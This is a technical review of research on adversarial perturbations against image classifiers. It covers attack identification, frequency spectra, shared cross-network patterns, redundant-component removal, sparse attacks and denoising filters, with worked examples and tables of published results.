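If each attack has its own pattern, a network should be able to learn to identify which attack produced a perturbation. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a patch attack that changes one small square. To vary the perturbations, they attacked four classifier architectures and used several settings for most of the attacks.

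A ResNet-18 then had to assign each image to one of the five attacks or to a "clean" class. On CIFAR-10 it was right 57.5% of the time when it received only the image, and 94.2% when it also received the true perturbation. A defender does not have the true perturbation, so Souri and colleagues built a system to estimate it:

1. A reconstruction network receives the altered image and estimates the original.
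2. Subtracting this estimate from the altered image leaves a residual, which serves as an estimate of the perturbation.
3. The ResNet-18 receives the altered image and the residual, and names the attack.

The two networks were trained together. The loss penalises misidentified attacks and three kinds of reconstruction error: differences in pixel values, differences in the internal features of a pretrained network, and wrong labels from an image classifier. The reconstruction network has no direct connection from input to output, because such a connection could carry the perturbation into the estimate of the original image.

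The accuracies for each class were as follows:

| Class | CIFAR-10, true perturbation | CIFAR-10, estimate | Tiny ImageNet, true perturbation | Tiny ImageNet, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 97.4% | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 66.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 71.6% | 74.1% | 92.7% | 57.7% |
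| Patch | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| All images | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Nearly all the errors on Tiny ImageNet involved DeepFool and the two Carlini-Wagner attacks. The system probably confused these with one another, because all three use differences between logits, and both DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack look for a small L2 change. On CIFAR-10, only the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack produced many errors. The system may have misclassified some of its perturbations as PGD, which used the same three L∞ limits, but this cannot be confirmed from per-class accuracies.

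Poor reconstruction explains part of the drop on Tiny ImageNet. After a PGD attack, reconstruction raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.1% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.3% to 37.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Souri and colleagues still identified PGD 99.9% of the time on both datasets, so a rough estimate of the perturbation was enough for that attack. But identification accuracy for the Carlini-Wagner attacks fell by 30 to 35 percentage points when the estimate replaced the true perturbation.

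Some classes were easy to identify because a clean image has a true perturbation of zero and a patch changes only one square. PGD perturbations may also stand out by their size rather than their pattern. The experiment did not include FGSM, L-BFGS or any generator, and every attack in the test was also in the training data. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) describes a related denoising method that reportedly generalises to unseen attack types, but it is designed to recover the perturbation rather than identify the attack.

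Souri and colleagues also found that the parts of the classifier that contributed most to its errors differed between attacks. PGD, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and the patch mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool mostly affected the earlier layers, and the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack affected almost all layers.

### The high-frequency claim

Researchers who propose defences often assume that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. For example, *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters* (Dang and Matsui, 2020) uses this assumption to explain why filters work but does not measure the perturbations' frequency spectrum.

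In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on the test images and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the successful perturbations. On a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the perturbations were high-frequency only relative to natural images.

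A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies can easily look like high-frequency noise, because few frequencies are low. In a 32 × 32 image, only 81 of the 1,024 frequency components have four cycles or fewer in each direction, so an even spectrum has about 8% of its energy there.

Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were instead concentrated at low frequencies and had a spectrum similar to that of natural images. Yin and colleagues also warn that any such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

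Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies that matter in a perturbation depend mostly on the dataset. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to find which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most influenced a ResNet-18's highest logit. For normally trained networks, these were high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but low and middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. The pattern persisted with a different architecture and with an L2 attack. It also persisted with smaller images, so image size alone does not explain it.

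This measures the network's sensitivity, not the perturbation. Maiya and colleagues argue that the two are proportional, but that holds at best for a single L2 step. Taking the gradient's sign, as FGSM and PGD do, changes the spectrum. If the gradient is a sine wave, its sign is a square wave, with about 81% of its energy at the original frequency, 9% at three times that frequency and the rest at higher frequencies. Signed attacks should therefore produce more high-frequency change than L2 attacks that start from the same gradient.

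Maiya and colleagues also ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time, which test vulnerability more directly. On CIFAR-10, normally trained networks were more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency attacks. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved resistance at all frequencies without reversing the trend across frequencies.

A further experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had removed 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency range. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 can apparently classify images using mainly the higher frequencies, which gives an attacker more to exploit at those frequencies.

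These results conflict with *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), which concludes that standard models rely more on high frequencies and robust models on low ones. Maiya and colleagues applied its measure to the larger datasets and found that normally trained networks already relied mostly on low frequencies. The earlier conclusion seems to hold for CIFAR-10 but not for neural networks in general.

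The spectrum of a perturbation depends on how the model was trained as well as on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) averaged 2,000 perturbations for each model and found more low-frequency energy when the model was biased towards low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for normal, low-frequency and robust models differed clearly in appearance and spectrum. Together with the results of Bernhard and colleagues, this is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations have no single typical spectrum.

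A network's frequency preference does not determine its robustness. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) left a network's spatial filters at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network. Smoothing these filters to remove their high frequencies improved accuracy under the strongest attack they tried by over 25% in relative terms. But learned filters also favour low frequencies, and networks that used them were less robust than those with random filters. The attacks were FGSM and two-step PGD, so a stronger attack might give different results.

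Recent work has not restored support for the high-frequency claim. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, the high-frequency attack succeeded on 82% of samples and the low-frequency attack on 79%. With 400 samples, that gap could easily be due to chance. *Frame the adversary*, from September 2026, still describes it as unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies, and attributes this to the lack of a principled theory.

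*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* measures perturbations in a way that would make attacks easier to compare. It computes a spectrum for each colour channel, averages it over all directions and divides it by the total energy, so that a larger perturbation does not have more energy at every frequency just because it is larger. It then groups the frequencies into octaves, each covering twice the range of the one below. The paper applies this to about 1,900 successful perturbations per network, but to compare networks, not attack methods.

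### Patterns shared between networks

The work on universal perturbations found weak directions that many images share on one network. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) looked for weak directions that many networks share on one image. They made ten copies of each of 200 ImageNet photographs, added slight random noise to each copy, and attacked every copy on 270 networks. For each photograph, they then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

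A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but averages across networks showed recognisable objects. In untargeted attacks, the average resembled a negative of the object in the photograph, as if the attack were subtracting it. Menn and colleagues call this masking. In targeted attacks, features of the target class could appear, an effect they call generation. Perturbations meant to make a Siamese cat be classified as a tiger made the fur more orange and the stripes more prominent.

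Masking was measured by inverting the untargeted perturbations and testing whether VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, could classify them with the original photograph's label. There were 20 classes, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Attack | One network | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
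| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

Twelve people did even better on the averages from the basic iterative method, with 80.7% accuracy after Menn and colleagues removed the highest and lowest scores in each group. Similar shapes appeared for all three attacks, so attacks with very different rules share at least part of their pattern.

This shared part may be too small to see in any one perturbation and still make up most of the average. If the perturbations from 270 networks all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.01 with one another, the shared part accounts for 1% of each perturbation's energy, and the rest is specific to the network. Averaging keeps the shared part and divides the energy of the rest by 270, so the shared part rises to about 73% of the average's energy.

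Averaging also improved transfer. Menn and colleagues gave all the perturbations the same L2 and L∞ sizes by taking the sign of each one and multiplying it by 0.02. Four networks not used in the averaging classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly, and random noise of the same size did not change that accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy with perturbations from one network | Accuracy with averaged perturbations |
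|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.0% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool | 68.3% | 15.2% |

The middle column excludes ResNet-50, the network that produced the single perturbations. Menn and colleagues conclude that recognisable content, not the noise, makes networks fail. Their results support this for transfer but not for attacks on a known network. ResNet-50's own perturbation from the basic iterative method reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbation left it at 13%, so the part that looks like noise helps against the network it came from. Averaging over 270 networks also favours changes that work on many of them, so the averaged perturbation would probably transfer better even if people could not recognise anything in it.

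Targeted attacks produced clear shapes mainly when the two classes looked alike. Menn and colleagues had difficulty obtaining them for changes such as cat to car. They suggest that perturbations from different networks can add different car features in different places, which then cancel when averaged. Perturbations from different networks therefore seem to be more similar in what they remove from an image than in what they add.

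Recognisable averages show that the perturbations have a common component, but none of these results shows how many independent directions they share. A few directions or a few hundred could produce such averages. Measuring the number would require collecting perturbations from each attack and computing their singular values, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for the directions perpendicular to decision boundaries.

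### Comparisons that include generators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure perturbations from FGSM, L-BFGS and a trained generator on the same images and network. Evidence about the structure of generated perturbations still comes mainly from separate experiments, such as those on the corner patterns of ATNs and the shapes in universal perturbations.

The nearest recent comparison is *Latent Transfer Attack*, whose method alters an image's encoding instead of its pixels. The attack uses a pretrained decoder but optimises the encoding separately for each image in 150 steps, so it is not a generator-based attack in the usual sense. Its perturbations were smooth, with most of their energy at low frequencies, probably in part because the decoder tends to turn small changes in the encoding into gradual changes in the image. The method also smooths the encoding every ten steps and favours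 changes that survive random resizing, both of which may contribute to the smoothness.

These perturbations transferred well to other networks. With ResNet-50 as the network under direct attack, they succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine networks, including ResNet-50. The best pixel-based attack reached 83.4%, and a variant of FGSM reached 52.2%. The advantage was greatest on four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The new attack averaged 86.5% on these, compared with 72.8% for the best alternative.

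The new attack penalises changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them, so some of its perturbations may have exceeded the nominal limit, which weakens the comparison. Using a generative model did not guarantee good transfer, since an attack based on a diffusion model averaged only 51.1%.

A checkerboard pattern alone does not identify the kind of attack. Baluja and Fischer found checkerboards in the output of generators with deconvolution layers, but Menn and colleagues found similar ones without a generator, by adding up perturbations for 1,000 noisy copies of an image on a single network. The classifier's own layers can probably produce the pattern too.

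## Redundant components and their removal

Some of the changes in a perturbation do little to produce the wrong label, like the change to the third pixel in the earlier linear example. In *Method for Improving Quality of Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen, Do Minh and colleagues (2022) call a change redundant if the adversarial example still gets the wrong label after that pixel is restored to its original value. They removed such changes from finished adversarial examples to see how much smaller the perturbations could be.

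### Redundant alone but not together

This definition tests one value at a time, so several changes can each count as redundant even when they can't all be removed together. Suppose an attack changes five pixels by the same amount. The changes add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the wrong label's score, for a total of 1.1, and the image keeps the wrong label as long as the total exceeds 0.55. Restoring any one pixel leaves at least 0.7, so all five changes are redundant by the definition. But restoring all five brings back the original image and its correct label.

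The number of changes that can go depends on the order in which one tries them:

| Attempt | Largest first | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore 0.4, leaving 0.7 | Restore 0.1, leaving 1.0 |
| 2 | Keep 0.3 (only 0.4 would remain) | Restore 0.1, leaving 0.9 |
| 3 | Keep 0.2 (only 0.5 would remain) | Restore 0.2, leaving 0.7 |
| 4 | Restore 0.1, leaving 0.6 | Keep 0.3 (only 0.4 would remain) |
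| 5 | Keep 0.1 (only 0.5 would remain) | Keep 0.4 (only 0.3 would remain) |

The first order removes two changes and the second removes three, which is the maximum because no single pixel contributes 0.55. The percentage of a perturbation reported as redundant, such as 80%, therefore depends on the removal procedure as well as the perturbation.

Redundancy also depends on the margin. If the label held only above 1.05, none of the five changes would be redundant. Spare margin may still be useful, for instance by helping the perturbation survive a filter.

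Restoring pixels is a natural way to reduce the L0 size, but scaling down every change sometimes reduces the L2 size more. In the example, restoring three of the five pixels lowers the L2 size by 37%. Multiplying every change by 0.51 also keeps the label, with a sum of 0.561, and lowers the L2 size by 49%. Restoring pixels works better than scaling when a few changes produce nearly all of the effect.

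In deep networks, however, restoring one pixel can alter the contribution of another. Some changes also lower the wrong label's score, so restoring those pixels widens the margin. Still, adding the separate effects can be a good approximation for small adjustments. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change only a few pixels, measured how the margin changed when one altered pixel was restored and another was altered instead. The result closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This doesn't show that the effects still add up when hundreds of pixels are restored at once.

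### Greedy removal in blocks

Nguyen and colleagues first describe a greedy method, which restores whatever it can as it goes along and never reconsiders a successful removal:

1. List the changed values from the top left of the image to the bottom right.
2. Divide the list into blocks of α values.
3. Restore one block at a time and classify the result. If the label changes, undo the restoration.
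4. Halve α, rounding down, and go through the remaining changes again. Stop after the pass with single values.

The block size α starts at 6 on MNIST, which gives passes with blocks of 6, 3 and 1. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 60. If an attack has changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the first pass takes 52 classifications, whereas testing one value at a time would take 3,072.

The block size can affect the result as well as the amount of computation. With α = 2 and the five pixels in their original order, the first block contributes 0.7 and has to stay. The second block contributes 0.3 and can go, as can the last pixel, which forms its own block. The pass over single values removes nothing more. This leaves the two largest contributions, which is the best possible result. Taking the pixels one at a time in the same order removed only two changes. With other numbers, blocks could just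 as easily make the result worse.

Because the method lists pixels by position, it uses up the spare margin on pixels at the top of the image, and the surviving changes probably collect towards the bottom. This bias should be strongest for FGSM, whose equal steps leave many small contributions everywhere. A picture of the surviving pixels would therefore be poor evidence of which parts of the image affect the classifier most.

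### Predicting redundancy with an autoencoder

The greedy method uses nothing from one image to help with the next, so Nguyen and colleagues trained an autoencoder to recognise redundant changes. It outputs the estimated probability that the change to each pixel value is redundant, instead of rebuilding the image.

Each changed value gets a training label of 1 if restoring it alone leaves the adversarial example's classification unchanged, and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder is trained on about 6,000 adversarial examples to minimise the binary cross-entropy between its output and these labels.

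For a new adversarial example, the procedure is as follows:

1. The autoencoder estimates a probability for every value.
2. Values with a probability above a threshold δ return to their originals.
3. If this changes the label, a higher threshold restores fewer values.
4. Once the label holds, the greedy method looks for further changes to remove.

The training labels have the same weakness as the definition. All five pixels in the linear example would get the label 1, so using the predictions of a perfect autoencoder would restore the whole image. The threshold helps only if the predicted probabilities differ between pixels. They probably do, because a weak contribution is redundant in almost every training example, while a strong one is redundant only where the margin is wide. If so, the probabilities can roughly rank the pixels, even though the labels do not.

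Nguyen and colleagues used thresholds of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 and averaged the results. The first restoration preserved the label for 87% to 92% of MNIST test examples and 81% to 86% of CIFAR-10 test examples. A threshold close to 1 nearly always preserves the label because it restores almost nothing.

The method is a tool for analysing attacks, not a defence. It needs the original image to restore the changed values, and a defender normally does not have that image, though an attacker does. A defender who had it could simply classify it. The method is also designed to preserve the wrong label.

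### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments covered FGSM, box-constrained L-BFGS and a version of ATN trained with cross-entropy and without the reranking function. Each test used about 1,000 adversarial examples that the autoencoder had not seen. The table shows how much the L0 and L2 sizes fell:

| Dataset and attack | L0, autoencoder and greedy | L0, greedy alone | L2, autoencoder and greedy | L2, greedy alone |
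|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 82.6% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, L-BFGS | 82.4% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| MNIST, ATN | 95.2% | 94.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 85.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L-BFGS | 83.9% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ATN | 86.5% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 66.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues summarise these results as reductions of 82% to 95% in L0 size and 56% to 81% in L2 size. The 56% figure appears to come from the greedy method, since the lowest L2 reduction for the combined method is 59.7%.

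The combined method did better than greedy removal alone in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but usually by less than three percentage points. Its main advantage is speed. It was 3.4 to 7.6 times faster than the greedy method, processing the test examples in 14 to 66 seconds rather than 80 to 261.

These times exclude training the autoencoder for 300 epochs and labelling its training data. On MNIST, labelling 6,000 examples takes up to 4.7 million single-value tests. If this preparation took an hour, the autoencoder would save time only after about 54,000 FGSM examples on MNIST.

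The large reductions for L-BFGS are surprising, since this attack is supposed to look for a small L2 change. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation ends at the decision boundary, so nothing in it is redundant. Nguyen and colleagues explain the excess by local minima. Another likely cause is the weight c on the distance term. They describe no search over c, and a poor choice would leave the adversarial examples far beyond the boundary. Either way, the 64% to 73% reduction in L2 size reflects how thoroughly they ran the attack more than it reflects L-BFGS perturbations in general.

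### Why the L2 size fell so far

For FGSM, the L2 reductions that Nguyen and colleagues report are larger than the L0 reductions imply. A perturbation that changes N values by ε each has an L2 size of ε√N. Restoring a fraction r of these values to their originals leaves an L2 size of ε√(N(1 − r)), so the L2 size falls by a fraction 1 − √(1 − r). The L0 reductions therefore imply L2 reductions of about 58% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, but the reported reductions are 68.9% and 81.1%.

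Averaging is one possible reason. Suppose one image loses 65% of its changes and another loses 99%. The average L0 reduction is 82%, for which the formula gives an L2 reduction of 58%. Applied to each image separately, the formula gives 41% and 90%, which average 65%. This gap grows as the images differ more. The CIFAR-10 figures would fit exactly if about 14.5% of the images lost nothing and each of the others kept only about eight of its 3,072 changes. This is an extreme case, but it shows that averaging could account for the whole difference.

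Clipping could also contribute if it made the remaining changes smaller than the removed ones. This is plausible on MNIST, where changes to the grey pixels at the edges of strokes may be clipped and may also matter to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, clipping would have to reduce the remaining changes to about half their original size on average, which is unlikely because it affects few values in photographs. The FGSM formula in the paper also has no clipping step. Averaging is therefore the better explanation, although only results for individual images could confirm it.

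The ATN results on MNIST differ in the opposite direction. If all the changes were the same size, restoring 95.2% of them would reduce the L2 size by 78%, but it fell by only 59.7%. The perturbations probably consist of a few large changes and many tiny reconstruction errors, in which case most of the redundant components have little to do with the attack.

These percentages come from a narrow test. Nguyen and colleagues used one pair of labels for each dataset, getting 9s classified as 4s on MNIST and trucks as horses on CIFAR-10. A 9 and a 4 look alike, so fooling the classifier may take fewer changed pixels for this pair than for most others. The networks were LeNet-5, a design from 1998, and AlexNet, which classified only 76% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The paper doesn't report the FGSM step size, which strongly affects how much of the perturbation is redundant. It also leaves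 to future work how the smaller perturbations affect defences.

### Redundancy on ImageNet

Perturbations of larger images also contain redundant parts. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed random parts of FGSM perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-152. At ε = 4/255 and 8/255, removing half of the perturbation barely improved accuracy. At ε = 8/255, removing 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. This test is looser than the one Nguyen and colleagues used, because it counts any wrong label, even if the label changes after the removal.

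A linear approximation of the loss predicts these results well. Restoring a random half of the pixels halves the expected rise in the linearised loss, as would halving ε. Half of a perturbation with ε = 8 should therefore reduce accuracy about as much as a whole one with ε = 4, and whole perturbations with ε = 4 and ε = 8 both reduced it to about 10%. A fifth of a perturbation with ε = 8 should be comparable to a whole one with ε = 1.6. Whole perturbations left accuracy at 16.4% for ε = 1 and 11% for ε = 2, close to the 17% in the removal experiment. Much of the redundancy at ε = 8 may be due to the step being several times larger than necessary.

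Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern across spatial frequencies. They used a wavelet transform to split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands. At ε = 8, removing the low band left accuracy at only 2%, and removing any one high band left it at 0%. Removing the low band together with two of the high bands raised accuracy to 70%. Each band was therefore nearly redundant only while the others remained.

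Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the importance of 13 × 13 pixel squares by restoring one at a time and measuring how much the true label's logit rose and the target label's logit fell. This captures interactions between pixels within a square, which testing single pixels misses.

Across 5,000 ImageNet examples, larger changes tended to be in the more important squares. The relationship was weaker for iterative FGSM than for the Carlini-Wagner attack and two attacks that favour sparse changes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to iterative FGSM's use of the gradient's sign.

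Xu and colleagues then left out the least important squares and ran the attacks again on the rest. The new attacks were more effective and changed far fewer pixels, without increasing the perturbation's norm. Rerunning an attack can adjust the changes to the remaining pixels, whereas greedy removal can only keep or cancel existing changes. The choice of pixels still mattered. When they restricted one attack to the region most important for the true label, the largest L2 change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The unrestricted attack had also relied on changes elsewhere to raise the target label's score.

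### Better orders for removal

If order matters, ranking the changes before removing them should help. PatternAttack, a 2023 method based on ATN, ranks them with two heuristics, JSMA and COI. JSMA comes from an earlier attack that used the network's gradients to choose the pixels with the most influence on the target label. PatternAttack reportedly cut perturbations from hundreds of changed pixels to one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though that is presumably the best case.

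PatternAttack also lets the user choose where the generator may make changes, such as across the whole image or only along the object's boundary. A narrower pattern leaves fewer changes to remove, so the final number of changed pixels depends on both the pattern and the ranking. Xu and colleagues point out that JSMA's ranking ignores how changes to different pixels interact. Testing redundancy one pixel at a time has the same weakness.

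The gradient at the adversarial example provides a similar ranking. Multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient estimates how much the change contributes to the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared these estimates with the true effect of removing each pixel. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65, and on a normally trained one it was 0.43. The gradient was much worse at predicting which new pixels to change, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.12 on the same networks. Removal is probably easier to predict because the changed pixel is already at its new value, whereas adding one requires estimating the effect of a large change.

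The ranking was less reliable on CIFAR-10. The correlation was at most 0.25 on seven of twelve networks. On two of those seven, both trained against sparse attacks, the gradient ranked the pixels in the wrong direction. A removal method that relies on gradients should therefore check the label after each step, as the greedy method does.

The best order of removal also depends on the goal. To make perturbations less visible, *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2022) removes changes from the most visually sensitive blocks first. These are usually smooth areas such as sky, where noise stands out. The method sorts the blocks by sensitivity and uses binary search to find how many it can restore to the original without undoing the attack. With 256 blocks, this takes about eight classifications.

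Binary search is fast but assumes that removing more blocks always makes the attack weaker. It can also stop at a block that matters to the classifier, even if many harmless blocks come later in the list. The greedy method would skip the important block and continue. He et al. accept a suboptimal result because binary search needs fewer classifications.

### Attacks that change few pixels from the start

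A removal method can cancel changes but cannot enlarge the ones it keeps. In the five-pixel example, it must keep at least two changed pixels, while an attack that could increase the first change by 40% would need only one. Sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, can enlarge individual changes so that fewer are needed.

Limiting the number of pixels a perturbation can change makes the search difficult. Suppose the limit is one pixel. If one perturbation changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, their average changes both and breaks the limit. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore not convex, and an optimiser cannot move in a straight line from one solution to the other while staying within it. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that single-step attacks perturb poorly chosen pixels under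 such a limit, which causes catastrophic overfitting when a network trains on the resulting images.

One remedy is to replace the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does this with a method called ATOS, which can limit the number of changed colour values, pixels or groups of pixels. The choice affects the perturbation's structure considerably, because 30 changed colour values could be spread over 30 pixels or confined to 10.

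*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares six sparse attacks:

- Sparse-PGD follows the gradient to choose both the pixels and their values, and accepts every step.
- Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random, gives them random extreme values and keeps a swap only if the loss improves.
- σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of the L0 size.
- PGD₀ takes gradient steps and then cuts the perturbation back to the permitted number of pixels.
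- GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the clean image.
- GRS, the study's own attack, uses the gradient to suggest swaps but keeps them only if the loss improves.

The table gives robust accuracy for some of the networks in the comparison. Lower values mean a stronger attack, and the Sparse-PGD column shows the better of two variants.

| Network and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel | GRS |
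|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained ResNet-18, 10 pixels | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks, 20 pixels | 9.4% | 7.2% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against sparse attacks, 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, normally trained ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 3.3% |
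| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 26.4% |

Changing ten pixels, or 1% of the image, fooled the normally trained CIFAR-10 network on almost every image. An FGSM perturbation that initially changed all 3,072 values would still change about 450 after the average reduction that Nguyen and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because their attacks were targeted and used another network. Still, the difference suggests that pruning a dense perturbation is a poor way to estimate how few pixels an attack needs.

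GreedyPixel performs poorly because it commits to an order early. GRS can replace any pixel it has chosen, as long as the loss improves. Making GRS accept every swap raised robust accuracy by 9 to 29 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which looks for the smallest number of pixels for each image instead of the best attack within a fixed limit.

The algorithm also influences how sparse a perturbation appears. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes, or a norm very close to it. A direct count of the changed values showed that, for most networks, the attack that had seemed sparser changed more values than the other. Both attacks generally produced less sparse perturbations against adversarially trained networks. This fits the idea that such networks rely less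 on a few sensitive pixels, so an attacker has to change more pixels.

A limit on the sum of absolute changes allows an attack to concentrate its changes in a few values or spread them across many. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a limit on the change to each value and varies it. This revealed differences between attacks in effectiveness and structure that a single test without the extra limit missed. An attack may therefore produce a sparse perturbation because the limits allow it, rather than because fooling the classifier requires it.

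An attack that changes only a few pixels can still be easy to detect. *USAD* (2026) tested statistical detectors against Sparse-PGD attacks that changed 10 to 100 pixels. The two best detectors had a detection power of 1.000 in nearly every setting, meaning that they missed almost no attacks.

### Redundant features are a different matter

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) use "redundancy" to describe features of the input, not unnecessary changes in a perturbation. They argue that adversarial examples exist because classifiers use more information than they need to identify the label. A successful one-pixel perturbation has no redundant component in Nguyen and colleagues' sense, but according to this theory it still exploits redundant features.

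Wang and colleagues' simplest example is a small network that decides whether two binary inputs are equal, but also receives a third, irrelevant input. They tried nine combinations of weights for the two connections from this third input. The network was right on all eight possible input combinations only when both weights were zero. With any other weights they tried, it was wrong on at least four.

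The general definition uses entropy, written H, which measures the average number of bits needed to describe a variable. Let T(X) be the features that the network extracts from an image X, and let T_min(X) be the features with the lowest entropy that still contain all the available information about the label Y. The redundancy is

R = H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X)).

If the features have an entropy of 3 bits but 1 bit is enough to determine the label, the redundancy is 2 bits. According to the main theorem, if a network's features contain all the information about the label and adversarial examples exist, the features must be redundant. The theorem doesn't show that redundancy is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist. Since nearly all practical networks probably have some redundancy, it also doesn't explain why some are much easier to fool than others.

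The proof also has a gap. It replaces the features of every adversarial example with those of an arbitrary clean image, and relies on the claim that the new features have lower entropy. Merging features in this way cannot raise the entropy, but it could discard information about the label, for instance if adversarial cats and dogs all received the features of the same clean cat. The proof requires the new features to retain this information but does not show that they do.

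Wang and colleagues also measured the complexity of clean and adversarial images by their size after JPEG compression. CIFAR-10 images averaged 741.36 bytes when clean, 872.40 after FGSM and 741.56 after the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner images fooled the network with almost no increase in size, so compressed size seems to reflect how much noise an attack adds rather than why it works.

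In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues examined features instead of images. As they used more adversarial examples in training, the networks became more robust and the entropy of their last-layer features fell. This result fits the theory better, but adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, and they did not test whether reducing redundancy alone would increase robustness.

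## Filtering with autoencoders and other denoisers

A filter can restore the correct label without removing the whole perturbation. Suppose the correct label leads by g logits on the clean image, and the wrong label leads by a margin of m logits after the attack. The attack has then shifted the difference between the two scores by g + m. If the filter only reduces this shift, it has to remove more than m/(g + m) of the shift to restore the correct label. With g = 6, this threshold is about 6% for a margin of 0.4 and 75% for a margin of 18.

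A filter can remove most of a perturbation, measured by L2 norm, and still fail if it leaves the part that changes the classifier's score. It also has to preserve the image, because blurring a photograph can reduce the correct label's lead over other labels, or even change the predicted label, without any attack.

### Averaging four pixels

On a row of four pixels, a filter that replaces each neighbouring pair with its average removes the perturbation (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε), because each pair averages to zero, but leaves (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) unchanged. Both perturbations have the same L0, L2 and L∞ sizes, so these measures can't be used to predict which one the filter removes.

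The filter shrinks a sparse perturbation by an intermediate amount. The perturbation (2ε, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm as the other two, and the filter turns it into (ε, ε, 0, 0), whose L2 norm is about 30% smaller.

Now suppose the wrong label's score is x₁ − 0.6x₂ + x₃ − 0.6x₄. FGSM follows the signs of the weights, so it produces the alternating perturbation. This raises the score by 3.2ε, but the filter removes the entire increase. The same filter also turns fine stripes with the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) into uniform grey, so a classifier that relies on the stripes can no longer use them.

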